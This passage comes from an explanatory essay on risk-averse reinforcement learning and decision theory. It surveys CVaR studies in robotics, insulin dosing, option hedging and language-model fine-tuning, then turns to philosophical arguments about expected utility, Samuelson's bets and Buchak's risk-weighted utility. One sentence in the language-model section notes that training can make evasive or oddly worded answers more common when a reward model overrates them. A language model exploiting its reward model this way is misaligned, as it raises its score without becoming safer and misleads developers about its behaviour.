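The most cautious agent took short steps on the ramp and was unable to climb it in about 30% of trials.

Fifteen trials are too few to measure these rates precisely. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 15 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 27% to 79%, so the difference between 55% and 60% on turf is uninformative. The larger difference on the ramp is better evidence.

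Zeng and Dixit also gave the robot a program that chose among the three agents based on the rewards it observed. On turf, the program ruled out the most cautious agent because its average reward was lower, even though it had the highest success rate. Choosing between agents by average reward can therefore undo the benefit of training them to avoid bad outcomes.

### Insulin, HIV treatment and options

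Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, tested a planner for insulin pumps on ten virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The planner predicts blood glucose with a learned model, simulates each candidate series of doses under many disturbances and picks the series with the best score. They compared a score based only on the average penalty across simulations with one that also included the variance and the average penalty in the worst simulations.

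The cautious score reduced the time patients spent with low blood glucose (below 70 mg/dL) by 2.3 percentage points on average and by 7.4 points for the worst-affected patients. Time in the target range rose by 2.8 points, so average control improved too. But in the analysed run, a separate safety program that keeps doses within fixed limits changed every dose the planner proposed, so the cautious score could have a different effect without those limits. Even with the cautious score, the worst-affected patients' time with low glucose rose from 11.0% to 37.4% when 5% of sensor readings were missing at random.

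In a simulator of HIV treatment, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) found that agents optimising a mix of expected return and CVaR over the worst 10% improved both when they applied the mix to the total return. Applying the same mix at each step improved CVaR only modestly.

In finance, results depend heavily on the period tested. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to hedge portfolios of options on the S&P 500 share index. The usual method, delta hedging, is to hold just enough of the index to cancel the effect of small price changes. The agent could hold more or less than this, and learned from data from 1996–2017 to improve its CVaR. On data from 2018–2023, its average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes was 77.7, compared with 80.2 for delta hedging, a reduction of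 3.1%. The reduction was 8.9% in volatile, falling markets, but in rising markets the agent did 7–10% worse.

The agent tended to position the portfolio to gain from further price falls, especially after prices had already dropped. Some of its advantage may therefore come from betting on the market's direction, and we can't tell from a single historical period whether that bet would usually make money. Chen and colleagues compared the agent with hedging rules and with similar agents trained on simulated prices, but not with one that maximised average profit, so it is unclear how much the risk measure itself contributed.

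### Language models: making bad answers rarer

Developers often fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The next state is the longer text, so for a given prompt all the randomness comes from the model's sampling. The return is usually the complete answer's score from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

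A language model can in principle avoid bad answers entirely, whereas no planner in the satellite problem can make a high-risk inspection safe. If the model always gave the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, it would have both the best mean score and the best CVaR. The two objectives conflict in practice because training is imperfect and because developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

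Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model that lets its user choose the level of caution after training. The user sets α, the fraction of worst answers that matters, and a small network adjusts some of the model's parameters to match. Training maximises

$$E_{\alpha}\,E_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y;\alpha))\big],$$

where x is a prompt, Y is a sampled answer and G is its score minus the penalty for departing from the original model. The formula takes the worst answers to each prompt separately and then averages over prompts. A prompt that gets uniformly bad answers therefore receives no extra weight.

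The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters. The table gives average safety scores over the worst 20% and worst 80% of answers. Higher scores mean less harmful answers.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable, set to 20% or 80% to match | 8.54 | 9.19 |

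The main comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned to maximise the mean. The closest is the one trained on the worst 90%, and the more cautious models beat it on both measures. The results were mixed in another task, which was to complete film reviews in a positive tone. The model trained on the worst 10% scored higher than the one trained on the worst 90% over the worst 20% of answers (0.66 against 0.29), but lower over the worst 80% (0.79 against 0.89).

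A better score for the worst answers doesn't necessarily mean fewer harmful ones. If the reward model overrates certain evasive or oddly worded answers, training can make these more common, which raises the score without improving safety. Liu and colleagues recognise this risk and also had another language model judge the answers, though no people rated them. The judge strongly preferred the adjustable model to the original one, but slightly preferred models trained separately for each level of caution to the adjustable one. The check didn't include the model trained on the worst 90%, so it can't confirm the largest difference in the table.

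Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, attack the problem at the sampling stage. Ordinary training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model happens to produce it. As the model improves, this happens less often and progress stalls. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find low-scoring answers that the first might still give. It aims at the distribution

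$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)},$$

where p is the first model's probability of answer y, r is the score and β sets how strongly to favour low scores. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1% and scores 5 points lower than all the others. At β = 1, its probability under σ is about 13%. RePULSe makes such answers less likely in the first model while ordinary training continues to raise the average score.

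Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a single prompt with two-token answers, so they could calculate the probability of a swear word almost exactly. With ordinary methods, the probability fell quickly and then levelled off. RePULSe reduced it much further at nearly the same average reward.

They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and counted answers that scored below a fixed threshold. They chose the threshold by reading examples, so that most answers below it were clearly bad, though some bad answers scored above it. RePULSe offered a better trade-off between average return and the frequency of low-scoring answers for both models, but for the smaller one this held only where such answers were already rare. Every method got the same number of samples, and because RePULSe needs samples from two models, the first model received only half as many updates as under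 ordinary training.

This handicap mattered when the penalty for departing from the original model was weaker, because the models then had more left to learn. Ordinary training, with twice as many updates, did far better. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to outperform it eventually with much more computation, but haven't tested this.

Designers can also apply CVaR without retraining. In *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, Liang and Yu (2026) used a mix of mean and CVaR to steer an image generator as it produced each picture. They report better results among the worst images and a competitive average.

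### Counting shortfalls or averaging them

Of these studies, only those by Abdin and by Zhao and colleagues measured the shortfall probability directly, as the chance of a return below zero or a score below a threshold. Zeng and Dixit counted failed trials, and Zhang and colleagues measured time with low glucose, which are also frequencies of bad outcomes but not of returns below a baseline. The hedging, HIV and risk-conditioned language model results use CVaR, which can improve because bad outcomes become rarer or milder. For example, the hedging agent's CVaR could have improved by 3.1% without any change in the number of large losses.

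### Learning from the worst few per cent

An agent that maximises CVaR over the worst 5% and collects 1,000 runs learns directly from about 50 of them. It would need 20 times as much data to learn from as many runs as an agent that maximises the mean. It may learn little even from those 50. If 30% of runs end in the same total failure, all of the worst 5% have the same return, so the agent can't learn from them which actions lead to success.

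In Zeng and Dixit's experiments, two methods that maximised CVaR directly learned less from successful runs during training, because the objective gives these runs little weight. Zeng and Dixit's own agents learned from every run by maximising the mean return, and used CVaR only as a constraint. But the constraint multiplies the influence of a bad run by 1/α, which is 20 when CVaR covers the worst 5% of runs, so a few bad runs can change the policy a lot. They therefore limited the size of each such change. A similar algorithm without the limit was unstable and took longer to learn.

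Rare failures may also be missing from the data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a driving task where a short route has a higher mean reward than a safe detour but ends in a crash about 27% of the time. The route crosses three dangerous squares, so if they are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10% of the time. Ten recorded crossings of one square would then have a 35% chance of including no crash. An agent that used CVaR but trusted the observed frequencies drove unsafely while it had too few observations of the danger. Another agent considered a set of probabilities compatible with the data and never crashed.

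*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) instead fits a curve to losses beyond a high threshold and uses it to estimate even larger ones. This makes better use of scarce data, but the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

The same counting problem applies to language models on a larger scale. Zhao and colleagues tested each trained version of their larger model on 10,000 answers. Even if none of those answers had been bad, the earlier rule for runs without a failure implies that the true rate could still be as high as 300,000 bad answers per billion.

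Results for bad outcomes can also vary widely between training runs. In the film-review task of Liu and colleagues, the standard deviation across five runs was about 0.25, larger than the difference between 0.79 and 0.89. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to drive through simulated intersections without traffic lights. An agent that maximised CVaR over the worst 25% committed a violation, such as a collision, on 10.1% of trips, compared with 15.2% for an agent that maximised the mean. The standard deviations were 2.0 and 5.7 points. If they describe variation across the three training runs, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors. In denser traffic, the rates were 15.5% and 28.5%, a difference of about two standard errors.

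The driving study also shows why an agent shouldn't be judged by its violations alone. When the car evaluated actions by only a very small fraction of outcomes, the worst ones, it treated ordinary traffic as dangerous and stopped. Adding a rigid safety filter had a similar effect. One version committed violations on only 4.6% of trips but got stuck on 86%.

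## Should the chance of doing worse matter beyond the mean?

The most cautious satellite planner in the previous section made a negative return less likely but lowered its average return by a quarter. Whether that was worthwhile depends on whether the chance of a bad outcome matters beyond its effect on the average. Economists and philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly using examples about money and saving lives.

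### Reasons to look beyond the mean

The mean is a good guide to what will happen when a choice is repeated many times independently. But Moldovan and Abbeel point out that some choices don't repeat. Saving for retirement takes most of a lifetime, a skydiver may not get a second try, and stock market conditions are never the same twice.

Even when a choice is repeated, the outcomes may fall on different people. Action B pays 10 nine times in ten and 20 otherwise. If 324 people each get one play of B instead of a certain 10.5, their average payoff will almost certainly be above 10.5, but about 292 of them will be worse off. Moldovan and Abbeel cite Amazon, which made its internal services optimise their performance at the 99.9th percentile because many customers can have a bad experience even when the average is good.

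Expected return already accounts for much of the harm from irreversible losses. Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 10.5 at every step on a safe route. On a risky route, each step has a 90% chance of earning 12 and a 10% chance of earning 2 and breaking the robot for good, after which it earns nothing. The risky route has the higher mean reward per step while the robot works, 11. But with a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 11/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 58, compared with 105 for the safe route. An agent that maximises expected return therefore takes the safe route without being risk-averse. Irreversibility is a reason to look beyond the mean only when the return leaves out part of what the agent would lose, for example because the simulation ends at a crash.

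The reward may also be wrong at the extremes. The can-collecting robot from the first section loses 3 points when someone has to rescue it. That may be about right if its battery dies in a corridor, but far too little if it is blocking a fire exit. Designers usually set rewards with ordinary outcomes in mind, so avoiding very low returns gives some protection against their mistakes. It doesn't help with harms that the reward leaves out.

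People may also have a duty not to gamble with what belongs to others. Buchak (2026) argues that taking a risk for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people. For example, action A pays 12 nine times in ten and 2 otherwise. Someone who objects to giving nine people 12 and a tenth person 2 may also object to exposing one person to a 10% chance of getting 2.

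Caution can seem reasonable even when every unit of the outcome matters equally. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, the philosopher Michael Zhao describes a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one, while the other is certain to save 400. Zhao expects many people to prefer saving the 400 and sees nothing obviously wrong with that, although he argues for the risky response.

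### The expected-utility reply

In expected-utility theory, the mean return can be the wrong objective. The agent instead maximises mean utility, where the utility of an outcome is a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it. If an agent's utility is the square root of its payoff, an extra unit of payoff adds less utility when the payoff is already high. Such an agent's mean utility is 3.29 for B, 3.26 for A and 3.24 for the certain 10.5. It prefers B to A, although they have the same mean and variance, because A's rare low payoff has much lower utility. The utility function already includes this aversion to risk, so the agent does not need to consider variance or tail probabilities separately.

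The theory doesn't determine which utility function to use. Zhao stresses that utility in this sense represents preferences that satisfy certain axioms, and need not equal money, lives saved or moral value. The axioms therefore don't imply that anyone should maximise the expected number of lives saved. An agent with a strongly curved utility for lives can satisfy the axioms and still choose to save the 400.

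*On expected utility, part 2* argues that such caution about lives is a mistake. It compares saving one person for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Suppose you draw one of 100 numbered balls and save all 1,000 people if you draw ball 1. It would be just as good to save one of them, Bob, if you draw ball 2 instead, because the two balls are equally likely. After enough such changes, you save ten people whichever ball you draw, which is better than saving one.

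This argument assumes much of what is in dispute. Moving Bob to ball 2 raises the chance of saving at least one person from 1% to 2%. Someone risk-averse about the number of lives saved would call that an improvement, so the final lottery could be better than the original.

Another argument in the essay doesn't need this assumption. Suppose 1,000 people are drowning, and the safe option would save one of them at random, while the risky option has a 1% chance of saving everyone and a 99% chance of saving no one. Each person has a 0.1% chance of surviving under the safe option and a 1% chance under the risky one, so all of them would want the risky one. The same test favours the risky response to the disease if the 400 survivors would be selected at random. It gives no clear answer when the risks fall on different people, as with a treatment that saves some patients and kills others.

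### A utility with a single step

An agent that maximises its chance of reaching a fixed baseline b is also maximising an expected utility. The utility is 1 if the return G is at least b and 0 otherwise, so its mean is

$$E[U(G)] = P(G \ge b) = 1 - P(G < b).$$

The shortfall probability is therefore compatible with expected utility, because it corresponds to one particular utility function. The question is whether anyone has reason to have that utility function.

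Taken literally, judging actions only by the chance of doing worse than a baseline is hard to defend. With a baseline of 10.5, the agent is indifferent between 10.4 and a loss of a million, and between 10.5 and a gain of a million. It would give up a certain 10.4 for a 1% chance of 10.5 and a 99% chance of ruin. The economist Paul Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) gives the example of a bet that wins a million dollars with probability 0.51 and loses a million otherwise. Few people could afford this bet and fewer would want it, but an agent that cared only about ending up richer would accept it.

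The step is more plausible when the real outcome depends on reaching a threshold. A bird may need a certain amount of food to survive the night, and a tenant needs enough money to cover the rent. But the exact threshold is often uncertain, and averaging over its possible values turns the step into a gradual rise. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 13, utility rises steadily from 0 at a payoff of 8 to 1 at a payoff of 13. The chance of reaching the threshold is then 72% with A, 46% with B and 50% with the certain 10.5.

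If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, the chance of reaching it rises in proportion to the payoff across all possible payoffs. Each option's chance of reaching the threshold is therefore its mean divided by 20, which is 55% for A and B and 52.5% for the certain 10.5. An agent with no idea where the threshold lies within the range of its payoffs can therefore maximise its chance of reaching it by maximising the mean.

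### Does repetition make the mean enough?

A single play of B falls short of 10.5 nine times in ten. Over 324 independent plays, the average payoff has a variance of 9/324 = 1/36, and its mean is 0.5 above the baseline. Cantelli's inequality then limits the chance of an average below 10.5 to

$$\frac{1/36}{1/36 + 1/4} = 0.1.$$

The true probability is about 0.07%. An agent that will face this choice 324 times and cares only about the total has a very strong reason to choose B.

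Repetition also helps when the goal is to hit a target rather than to get as much as possible. Suppose a household eats 21 apples a week and wants to keep five in reserve. Every week, the household asks a robot to buy 26 apples minus the number still in stock. If the robot buys e apples too many or too few, the household has 26 + e or 26 − e after the trip, and the next order corrects the error. The robot only has to buy the right number on average, provided that the apples don't spoil and no trip leaves the household more than five short of 26.

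None of this shows that someone should accept a single play. Samuelson offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused, saying that he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. Samuelson called the colleague's reasoning a fallacy, even though the chance of losing money over 100 tosses is only about 1 in 2,300.

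He proved that if an agent would refuse a bet at every level of wealth it might reach, it must also refuse any series of such bets. Let W be the agent's wealth, U its utility, and X₁ and X₂ the results of two independent bets. Then

$$E[U(W + X_1 + X_2)] < E[U(W + X_1)] < U(W).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the agent would refuse the second bet whatever the result of the first, and the right-hand one holds because it would refuse the first bet. The same argument extends the result to any number of bets.

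Samuelson explains that adding bets is different from dividing one bet into smaller parts. Over 324 plays, the standard deviation of B's average payoff drops from 3 to 0.17, but its total payoff's standard deviation rises from 3 to 54, and the largest possible shortfall grows from 0.5 to 162. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers doubles its largest possible loss, whereas sharing the same ships among twice as many owners halves each owner's loss. Samuelson's colleague should therefore have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1.

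The theorem depends heavily on its condition that the agent would refuse at every level of wealth. An agent with utility −e^(−0.2x), where x is its wealth, meets this condition for B. It values B at about 10.45, so it prefers the certain 10.5. It also refuses 324 plays, even though the chance of ending up behind is only 0.07%. But this agent would also rather lose 50 for certain than face a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing 100, which few people would find sensible.

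A milder kind of caution leads to the colleague's answer. Suppose an agent compares its total with the baseline's and counts each unit of shortfall three times as heavily as a unit of gain. One play of B scores 0.1 × 9.5 − 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.4, so the agent refuses. For 324 plays, the average gain is 162 and the expected shortfall is less than 0.01, so it accepts. This is consistent with Samuelson's theorem, because the agent would accept a single play once it was far ahead or far behind. Samuelson warned that a long series can be worth taking if single bets become acceptable at higher incomes. According to Zhao, Ross's *Adding Risks* (1999) shows that, under mild conditions, an agent will accept a long enough series of independent bets with positive means unless its dislike of losses grows exponentially or faster.

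Zhao uses this result to argue for maximising expected moral value even in choices that never recur. The bets in the series don't have to be identical, so a one-off decision can count as part of the long series of different decisions that a person, or people in general, will face. The argument then has two steps:

- Almost everyone would prefer a policy of always taking the option with the higher mean to a policy of always playing safe.
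- People should act on the policy they prefer, even if they would choose differently when looking at one decision alone.

With 100 independent outbreaks like the one in Zhao's example, the risky policy has only about a 1.8% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. (Zhao's figure of 2.8% includes the chance of a tie.)

The second step is more controversial. A cautious person who reasons backwards will play safe in the last decision, and so may play safe in the one before it, and so on. They could end up with a series of choices they like less than the risky policy. Zhao recommends resolute choice, which means choosing the best plan at the start and then following it. The planning section described an agent that did something similar by recording how much return it still needed. But someone near the end of life has few decisions left over which luck could even out, and may ask why a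 plan made decades ago should still bind them. Zhao concedes that the argument gives such a person no reason to maximise the mean.

The argument also fails when one decision has far higher stakes than all the others together, or when the outcomes depend on the same chance event. If a single draw decided all 324 plays of B, the average would still fall below 10.5 nine times in ten. Zhao also excludes choices that actively impose a risk of harm on people, so the argument is no reply to someone who objects to such risks.

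### Risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that even a well-chosen utility function leaves something out. According to *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), a rational decision involves utilities, probabilities and a separate attitude to risk. Her theory builds up the value of an action in steps from its worst outcome. If the possible utilities from worst to best are u₁, …, uₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

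$$\mathrm{REU} = u_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{n} r\big(P(U \ge u_j)\big)\,(u_j - u_{j-1}).$$

The agent is sure of at least u₁, and each further term is a possible improvement multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of getting it. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that r must be continuous and strictly increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p for all p between 0 and 1, the agent gives uncertain improvements less weight than they get in expected utility.

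The table shows the results for A and B when utility equals the payoff.

| Risk function | A | B | Certain 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 11 | 11 | 10.5 |
| r(p) = p² | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| r(p) = p³ | 9.29 | 10.01 | 10.5 |

With r(p) = p², the score is the mean minus the Gini deviation, so A and B still tie. CVaR has the same form but lies outside the theory because its risk function isn't strictly increasing. The function stays at zero for improvements that only the better outcomes reach.

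The main evidence that people think this way is the Allais paradox. In one version, someone draws a number from 1 to 100 and wins one of the following prizes, in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Safe ticket | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Risky ticket | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Most people prefer the certain million to the gamble but prefer the risky ticket to the safe one. Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* uses this pattern to contrast the two theories. Maximizing expected utility cannot produce both preferences, whatever the utility function. The certain million and the gamble pay the same on numbers 12–100, and so do the two tickets, so under the independence condition only numbers 1–11 should affect either choice, and on those numbers the two choices are identical. Buchak's theory gives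 up this condition. If the prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and r(p) = p², her theory scores the certain million at 1 and the gamble at 0.990, but the risky ticket at 0.020 and the safe one at 0.012.

Critics reply that the same agent is inconsistent over time. Suppose it chooses the certain million, then learns that the number is 11 or lower while it can still switch to the gamble. The gamble now has a 10/11 chance of paying five million and scores 1.65, against 1 for the certain million, so the agent will pay a small fee to switch. It will switch even if it foresaw this at the start, so planning to take the certain million would actually leave it with the gamble. It would therefore pay not to learn anything about the number before the prize is settled. Briggs's *Risk* lists paying to change one's mind and avoiding information among the objections to the theory.

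A resolute agent avoids both problems if it ignores the offer to switch, but it must then act against its current preference. Buchak maintains that risk-weighted agents are rational, but accepts that objections by Briggs and by Richard Pettigrew reveal some drawbacks of the theory. Briggs objects that these agents lose a valuable way of simplifying their decisions. In reinforcement learning, the drawback is that the agent generally has to keep a record of past rewards, as described in the planning section.

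### Aversion to making a negative difference

Many charity donors dislike the thought that their money might achieve nothing or do harm. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from ordinary risk aversion. An ordinarily risk-averse donor wants to avoid outcomes in which the world goes badly, whereas a donor with difference-making risk aversion is cautious about how much better or worse things turn out than if they had done nothing.

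Greaves and colleagues show that this kind of caution can favour an option that is worse by any reasonable standard of how good the world is. A coin toss determines how good the outcome will be.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Difference on heads | Difference on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady help | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Uneven help | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Uneven help leads to 10 or 25 with equal chance, and steady help to 10 or 20, so uneven help is first-order dominant. Steady help, however, is certain to make a difference of 10. A donor whose utility is the square root of the difference scores steady help at 3.16 and uneven help at 2.5, and picks the dominated option. This donor would pick it even if the 25 were any number below 40. (The paper gives a limit of 22.5, apparently by mistake.)

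The problem can get worse when several people act this way. Suppose two donors each choose between saving two lives for certain, while causing a small harm equivalent to 0.1 lives, and taking a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. A donor who is averse enough to making no difference takes the safe option. If both do, the result is worth 3.8 lives, whereas two gambles would have saved four for certain. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences aren't purely benevolent, and suggest that they may come from a wish for a meaningful life.

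Judging the total instead of the difference can also make an apparently bad bet look good. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) shows that if an agent is uncertain enough about the background, meaning everything its choice doesn't affect, stochastic dominance supports much of what expected-value reasoning recommends. For example, suppose the payoff is added to an independent background amount with a standard deviation of about 14, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has exponential tails. The chance of a total below 10.5 is then 49.1% with B and 50% with the certain 10.5. B is also less likely to fall short of any other threshold, although on its own it pays less than 10.5 nine times in ten. B no longer dominates if the standard deviation of the background is less than about 8.

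One reply to Greaves and colleagues is that benevolence isn't the only thing that matters. They accept this and stop short of calling the preferences immoral. A doctor, for example, may have a special duty not to kill a patient who would have recovered, which was the motive for penalising counterfactual harm. Another defence is that people usually know far more about the difference their action will make than about the total amount of good in the world. This can justify attending to the difference as a rule of thumb, although the rule needs a check for dominated options.

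*Better difference-making views* is sympathetic to the aim but objects to the usual way of pursuing it. Suppose doing nothing leads to a tornado if a coin lands heads, and acting leads to one if it lands tails. The two options are equally good overall, but a difference-making agent prefers to do nothing, because it gives more weight to the tornado it might cause than to the one it might prevent. Almost any action has remote effects of this kind, so such an agent will generally favour inaction.

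One of the essay's remedies is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin-toss example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, steady help gives 10 and 20, and uneven help gives 10 and 25. Compared with doing nothing, steady help then gains 10 and 10 and uneven help gains 10 and 15, so the agent picks uneven help, the dominant option. Wiltzer and colleagues derived the same quantile pairing from axioms, and both versions have the drawback of ignoring what would really have happened without the action.

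### Choosing whatever is more likely to win

An agent could compare the options with each other instead of with doing nothing, and pick whichever is more likely to do better. The tuberculosis treatments discussed earlier showed that these preferences can form a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Four dice designed by the statistician Bradley Efron are a clear example.

| Die | Faces | Mean | Chance of at least 3 | Chance of at least 5 |
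|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 | 67% | 0% |
| Blue | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Green | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 | 33% | 33% |
| White | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 50% | 50% |

Red beats blue whenever red rolls a 4, which happens two times in three. Blue beats green whenever green rolls a 2, which is also two times in three. Green beats white with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and white beats red with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. An agent that paid a small fee each time to swap its die for one more likely to win could go from red to white, green, blue and back to red, and end up with less money than it started with.

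Samuelson made the same objection to this rule in 1963. In his example, one bet is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, and another is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. Under the rule, the first bet is better than not betting, and not betting is better than the second bet. But if the bets are independent, the second beats the first about three times in four, so the preferences form a cycle. Greaves and colleagues note that difference-making risk aversion also leads to cycles if the agent measures the difference between each pair of options instead of comparing each option with doing nothing.

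As with the treatments, comparing every option with one fixed baseline prevents such circles. For a baseline of 3, the order is blue, red, white, green. For a baseline of 5, it is white, then green, with red and blue tied for last. The baseline can also be random, as long as it is the same for every comparison and independent of the options. If it is a separate roll of the red die, white beats it 67% of the time, green 56% and blue 33%. These percentages are again expected utilities, where the utility of each number is the chance that the red die rolls lower. If the baseline is a roll of the blue die instead, red beats it 67% of the time, white 50% and green 33%.
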